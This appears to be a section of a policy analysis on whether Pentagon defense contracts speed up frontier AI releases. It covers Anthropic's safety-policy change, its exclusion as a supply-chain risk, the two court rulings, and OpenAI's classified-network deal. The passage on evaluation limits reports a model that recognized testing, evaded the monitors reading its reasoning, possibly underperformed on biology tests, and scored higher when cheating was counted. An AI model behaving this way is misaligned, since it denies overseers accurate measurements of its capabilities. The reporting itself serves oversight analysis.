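Anthropic's change to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the hardest development to reconcile with the view that the Pentagon had no influence. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026. Anthropic would now keep developing such models if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor explained that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic said it would instead publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk.

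At the time, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over limits on military use. Three days later OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic the following week.

Anthropic's stated reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its rivals raced ahead. The company also said that a developer could hardly meet the strictest safeguards alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulating AI. CNN cited a person familiar with the matter who said the change was unrelated to the Pentagon talks. This is a direct denial, but it isn't strong evidence, because the source is anonymous and likely has an interest in protecting the company.

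The substance of the change also counts against a link. The Pentagon was demanding fewer limits on how it could use Claude, while the promise to pause was about whether Anthropic would train and release its next model. Dropping the promise gave the Pentagon nothing it was asking for. Within days, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand at the risk of losing all its military business, which would be odd if it had just given up a central safety commitment to please the Pentagon.

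OpenAI had already made its own requirements depend on rivals' behavior ten months earlier, before it had a Pentagon agreement. Anthropic went further by giving up a promise to stop, but both companies were responding to the same risk, that a developer holding back alone would only let a less careful one take the lead. Rewriting a framework this long usually takes months, so Anthropic had probably started before the dispute peaked.

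A less direct connection is still possible. A company that expected to lose government business might have been more anxious to keep up with its rivals in other markets. Its executives might also have wanted fewer public commitments that officials could use to portray it as an unreliable supplier. The remark about the political climate gives this some support, since the Pentagon was part of that climate and Hegseth had told officials in his January memorandum to treat slowness as the greater danger. That pressure, though, would have come from the government's general attitude to AI rather than from a contract.

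The exclusion came a week after the new policy took effect, so it can't have caused the policy, although the threat of exclusion could have. Finding out whether it did would require drafts of the policy from before the dispute, or messages in which executives discussed the policy and the dispute together.

The practical effect has been smaller than the wording suggests. Anthropic paused parts of its training that summer, when the old promise no longer applied, and it has kept publishing system cards. But those pauses lasted weeks and followed embarrassing incidents. The promise mattered most if a developer had a model it couldn't make safe and a rival was about to release something similar. Anthropic has now said that it might not stop in that situation.

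### What these records measure badly

Nearly all of this evidence concerns outside testing, because system cards rarely say how long a developer's own staff spent testing a model. A company could cut its internal testing from eight weeks to four and publish a card with the same headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has long sections on deception, on obeying restrictions and on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. These show what kinds of tests OpenAI ran, but their length doesn't show whether anyone had to stop testing early.

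Even a stated evaluation period can be misleading. METR published a log of its two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version of the model on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7, which OpenAI confirmed on November 11 was the final version. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected most of its published results after that warning, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. The two-week evaluation therefore depended largely on a couple of days of testing, plus whatever METR could add before it published on November 19.

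The kind of access matters as well as its length. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and gave it a version with fewer safeguards, which can reveal more than an extra week with the ordinary product. METR (2026) didn't state how long it had access. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

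The dates listed for model cards can also mislead. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives only the latest update for Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 27, 2025, so someone relying on that list wouldn't learn that the first card came out in April, three weeks late.

Finally, testers may learn less from a week with newer models than they did with older ones. METR estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi suspects that it recognized it was being tested on biology and underperformed, whether or not by conscious choice. That is speculation,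 but if he is right, four outside testers may have learned less about GPT-6.2 than METR alone learned about GPT-5.

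## What happened when Anthropic refused terms and OpenAI accepted them

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms the Pentagon had demanded, and within a week the Pentagon had barred the company from its supply chain. OpenAI signed an agreement the day after the refusal. The dispute was over what the military may do with a model, and none of the Pentagon's public demands concerned a release date. The episode is therefore weak evidence that defense contracts make AI companies release faster, even though no other frontier developer has come under such open pressure from the Pentagon.

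### The talks and the deadline

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to bring Claude to GenAI.mil. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), officials objected to a clause in Anthropic's terms of use that barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. They wanted the terms to allow "all lawful uses", similar to the wording Hegseth ordered for AI contracts in January.

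The talks came to include a follow-up to the 2025 agreement that would cover classified networks. Claude was already running on some of those networks, and Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put a model on them, in June 2024. So the Pentagon was trying to change the terms for a model it already used.

On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for two exceptions to lawful use in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he thinks the law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of anyone. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human, mostly because he thought today's models weren't reliable enough to run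 them, though he wrote that they might one day be critical to national defense. He said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make such weapons more reliable and that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. That 1950 law lets the president make companies put defense orders first. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the deadline was Friday, February 27. On Thursday, Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

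On the Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said the company hadn't yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House. Anthropic received the formal letter on March 4. The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two sides had had productive conversations even after Hegseth's announcement. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military had moved to other models.

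### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
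| Early ruling | March 26: judge pauses the ban | April: court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: judge strikes it down | September 25: court upholds it, 2–1 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing apparently pending |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". Lin still left the Pentagon free to choose a different AI vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported, so a developer that wins in court can still lose the customer.

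The Washington court disagreed about the motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a particular contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

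The majority also took a broad view of what makes a supplier risky. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

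On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

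The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an article about the interview. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Amodei described in February, when he said the military was already using Claude for operational planning. Michael may have been exaggerating, or the written terms may have been stricter than Amodei's summary.

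### OpenAI's quick agreement

OpenAI reportedly completed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, one day after Amodei's public refusal and on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published a blog post defending the deal. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", and Amodei noted in March that even OpenAI had described it as confusing.

OpenAI had apparently agreed to an earlier expansion of its 2025 agreement on February 6. That expansion may have been for GenAI.mil, since OpenAI's work on the portal began the same month. Either way, the lawyers already had a recent contract to amend that week, which makes a final round of a day or two less surprising.

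Hurried negotiations can leave a contract vague about what it allows. OpenAI says its agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions. If so, OpenAI got both of the exceptions that Anthropic asked for, plus a third. But The Intercept concluded that the wording still permits any use the government considers legal. Even real limits could add little, for example if they ban only surveillance that is already illegal.

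The contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which might settle some of this, but the Pentagon redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents it received, though those documents didn't include the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

The record shows that OpenAI and the military agreed terms hastily, but not that OpenAI rushed the testing of a model. The February agreement let the military use tools that OpenAI had been developing since the summer of 2025 on classified networks, so OpenAI didn't need a new model to sign. It released GPT-5.4 in March, but a model that close to launch was probably already in testing before the final talks began.

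Rushing a contract also does different damage from rushing a release. If the contract is unclear about surveillance, the parties can amend it the following week without ordinary ChatGPT users being affected in the meantime, whereas if OpenAI skips a test and misses a dangerous ability, everyone gets the faulty model on the day of release. A bad contract can still make a faulty model more harmful, because a developer with no right to see how the military uses its model may not learn about a failure. But that problem would arise after military deployment, and it could happen even with a model that OpenAI had tested for months.

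It isn't clear whether the quick signature also got OpenAI's models onto classified systems quickly, since there is no public date for their arrival.

### What replaceable suppliers can ask for

The Pentagon soon made deals with Google and xAI too, and on May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies for classified networks. In June it said it "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", as Fortune (2026) reported, and that troops would get a "diverse suite" of AI tools.

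Not all eight companies could replace Anthropic. Nvidia, for instance, mainly sells chips, and Reflection hadn't yet released a model. Of the eight, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) had signed the 2025 agreements to build prototypes with their own frontier models. Having three such companies is still enough to change how the Pentagon bargains with each of them.

The longer a customer would need to replace a supplier, the more easily the supplier can ask for extra time. In mid-June, about 15 weeks after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. If an office depends on one model and would need 15 weeks to switch, officials will probably agree to wait six more weeks for the developer to test a new version, because switching would take longer.

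But suppose three rival models already run on the same network and the office can switch in a week. Officials can then be more patient about a delay, but they also have less reason to return to the delayed developer. That developer may never hear a complaint, but its share of the work could be smaller when the new version arrives.

The same applies when a developer negotiates a contract. It might want a clause letting it withhold a new model from the military until it finishes its own tests. The military would have to take that demand seriously if it had only one supplier, but with three it can give the work to a company that doesn't insist on the clause. This is a prediction that the dispute has not confirmed, because no developer is publicly known to have asked for such a clause.

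Anthropic's experience suggests that being hard to replace doesn't always give a developer enough bargaining power. Claude was so embedded in military work that US Central Command reportedly used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had banned it. The Pentagon had until September 30, almost seven months after the exclusion, to end all its work with the company. It accepted that disruption in the middle of a war because it wouldn't accept two limits on use. Anthropic's offer to help with the transition was responsible, but it reduced the disruption for the Pentagon and so weakened the company's bargaining position.

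The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons doesn't show that it would have refused a request for more time. A six-week delay would probably be easier to grant, because the ban would last as long as the contract.

A developer also keeps some bargaining power if it offers something no one else does. In May, two months after the exclusion, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was unusually good at finding and repairing security flaws. He said the whole government was dealing with it. The Pentagon's designation evidently didn't stop officials from taking an interest in a model they couldn't get elsewhere.

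### What exclusion cost Anthropic

The contract itself was a small loss. But Anthropic told the California court in March that the government's ban could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

The difference comes mostly from other customers. The order Judge Lin reviewed would have stopped defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Many large companies do some defense work, and a cautious one might drop Claude everywhere rather than track which employees could use it. Anthropic argued from the start that the law allowed the Pentagon to restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

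The judges in Washington thought the cost was much smaller. In April they declined to suspend the designation, describing the cost as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They were weighing that harm against military needs during a war and reviewing only one of the two designations, so they weren't necessarily rejecting Anthropic's estimate.

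Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue grew a great deal. The May figure comes from Particle News, a news aggregator, and the others appear in the earlier comparison with Pentagon spending.

| Period | Annualized revenue | State of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | Talks over terms |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | Pentagon excludes Anthropic |
| Early May 2026 | $47 billion | Designation partly blocked |
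| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | One court win and one loss |

These numbers come from different sources and may not all use the same accounting, but no plausible correction would turn this into a decline. If the exclusion cost Anthropic $5 billion a year, which is one way to read "billions", annualized third-quarter revenue would have been $73 billion without it. The exclusion would then have reduced revenue by about 7 percent, which is a serious loss for shareholders but doesn't threaten the company's survival.

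Investors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper *Adevărul*. The shares closed 17 percent above the offer price. They fell the next morning, around the time of Michael's interview, but were still trading above the offer price, and new shares often lose some of their first-day gain.

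The courts reduced the penalty, so Anthropic's growth doesn't show that exclusion alone does little financial harm. Lin paused the wider ban in late March and delayed her order by only a week to let the government appeal. The most expensive part of the penalty may therefore have applied in full for little more than a month. If it had lasted all year, more of Anthropic's customers might have left.

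Other parts of the government could also hurt Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance, Mint reported. The department later lifted the restrictions. While they lasted, they probably cost Anthropic more per day than losing the Pentagon as a customer did. They also worked against release, because they kept powerful models from customers.

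### What other developers might conclude

One reading of these events is that developers will now do what the Pentagon asks. Anthropic's three main rivals signed soon after seeing what happened to it. The September ruling strengthens this reading because it allows the Pentagon to use the law against a supplier that isn't hostile. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that officials could use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military requirements.

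It's less clear that the rivals signed out of fear. They had been working with the Pentagon since 2025 and wanted more of its business, and Anthropic's departure left a gap to fill. OpenAI also claims it kept limits of its own, and Michael said in May that guardrails were still negotiable. An outside company might conclude that it should negotiate quietly or accept softer wording rather than give in completely.

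Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and prospered, but few companies could do the same. Government contracts brought in less than one percent of Anthropic's revenue, its products were selling extremely well, and it could afford a long fight in two courts. SpaceX, which depends heavily on government business, would risk far more in a similar dispute. So might a young company like Reflection, if military work were a large part of its early revenue.

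Each reading seems right about different companies. A developer with large commercial sales can refuse the Pentagon, though it has less reason to if it agrees with what the Pentagon wants, while a developer that needs the government can't refuse. This mostly supports the view that defense contracts change little at the largest developers, since their commercial revenue makes the Pentagon's money unimportant to them and protects them from its threats.

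### How far the dispute bears on speed

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons comes closest to an argument about speed. He argued that the technology isn't ready for this use yet, and he offered to help make it ready. If the Pentagon had accepted, Anthropic would in effect have delayed one military use of Claude until the model was more reliable. Under "all lawful uses", officials alone decide when a model is ready. That could make risky military deployments happen sooner, but it wouldn't change how long Anthropic tested Claude or when it released the model to the public. Amodei also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions hadn't slowed the military's adoption of its models.

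The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove safeguards from a model it already had. Because the Act puts defense orders first, it might in principle also let officials demand a new model by a certain date, which would have been more relevant to release speed. The Pentagon ended up using the supply chain statutes instead.

The penalty could still affect release dates by making developers more afraid of displeasing the Pentagon. In the earlier condition for cutting a week of testing, the defense gain, D, was usually tiny because the contracts were small. A designation could cost a developer far more than a contract is worth. Suppose a designation would cost OpenAI $5 billion and delaying a launch by a week raised the chance of designation by one percentage point. Avoiding that risk would be worth $50 million, more than the $38.5 million commercial gain from launching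 a week sooner in the earlier example. If the delay raised the chance by only a tenth of a point, avoiding it would be worth $5 million, still more than a week's share of the full contract ceiling.

So fear of punishment could matter much more than the contract money, but only if developers think they might be punished for a delay. They have little reason to think so. OpenAI paused training and canceled a release in September, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon threatened it. According to the Washington court, Anthropic's offense was refusing a contract term.

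The ruling gives developers more reason to worry about models the military already has than about unreleased ones. According to National Law Review, the court was concerned that a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers operationally necessary. A developer that withdrew a deployed model after finding a dangerous fault might fit that description, but one that spent another month testing an unreleased model would fit it much less well, because the military can't yet depend on a model it has never used. The ruling could therefore lead a careful company to test for longer before delivery, as could the June directive's limits on changing deployed systems.
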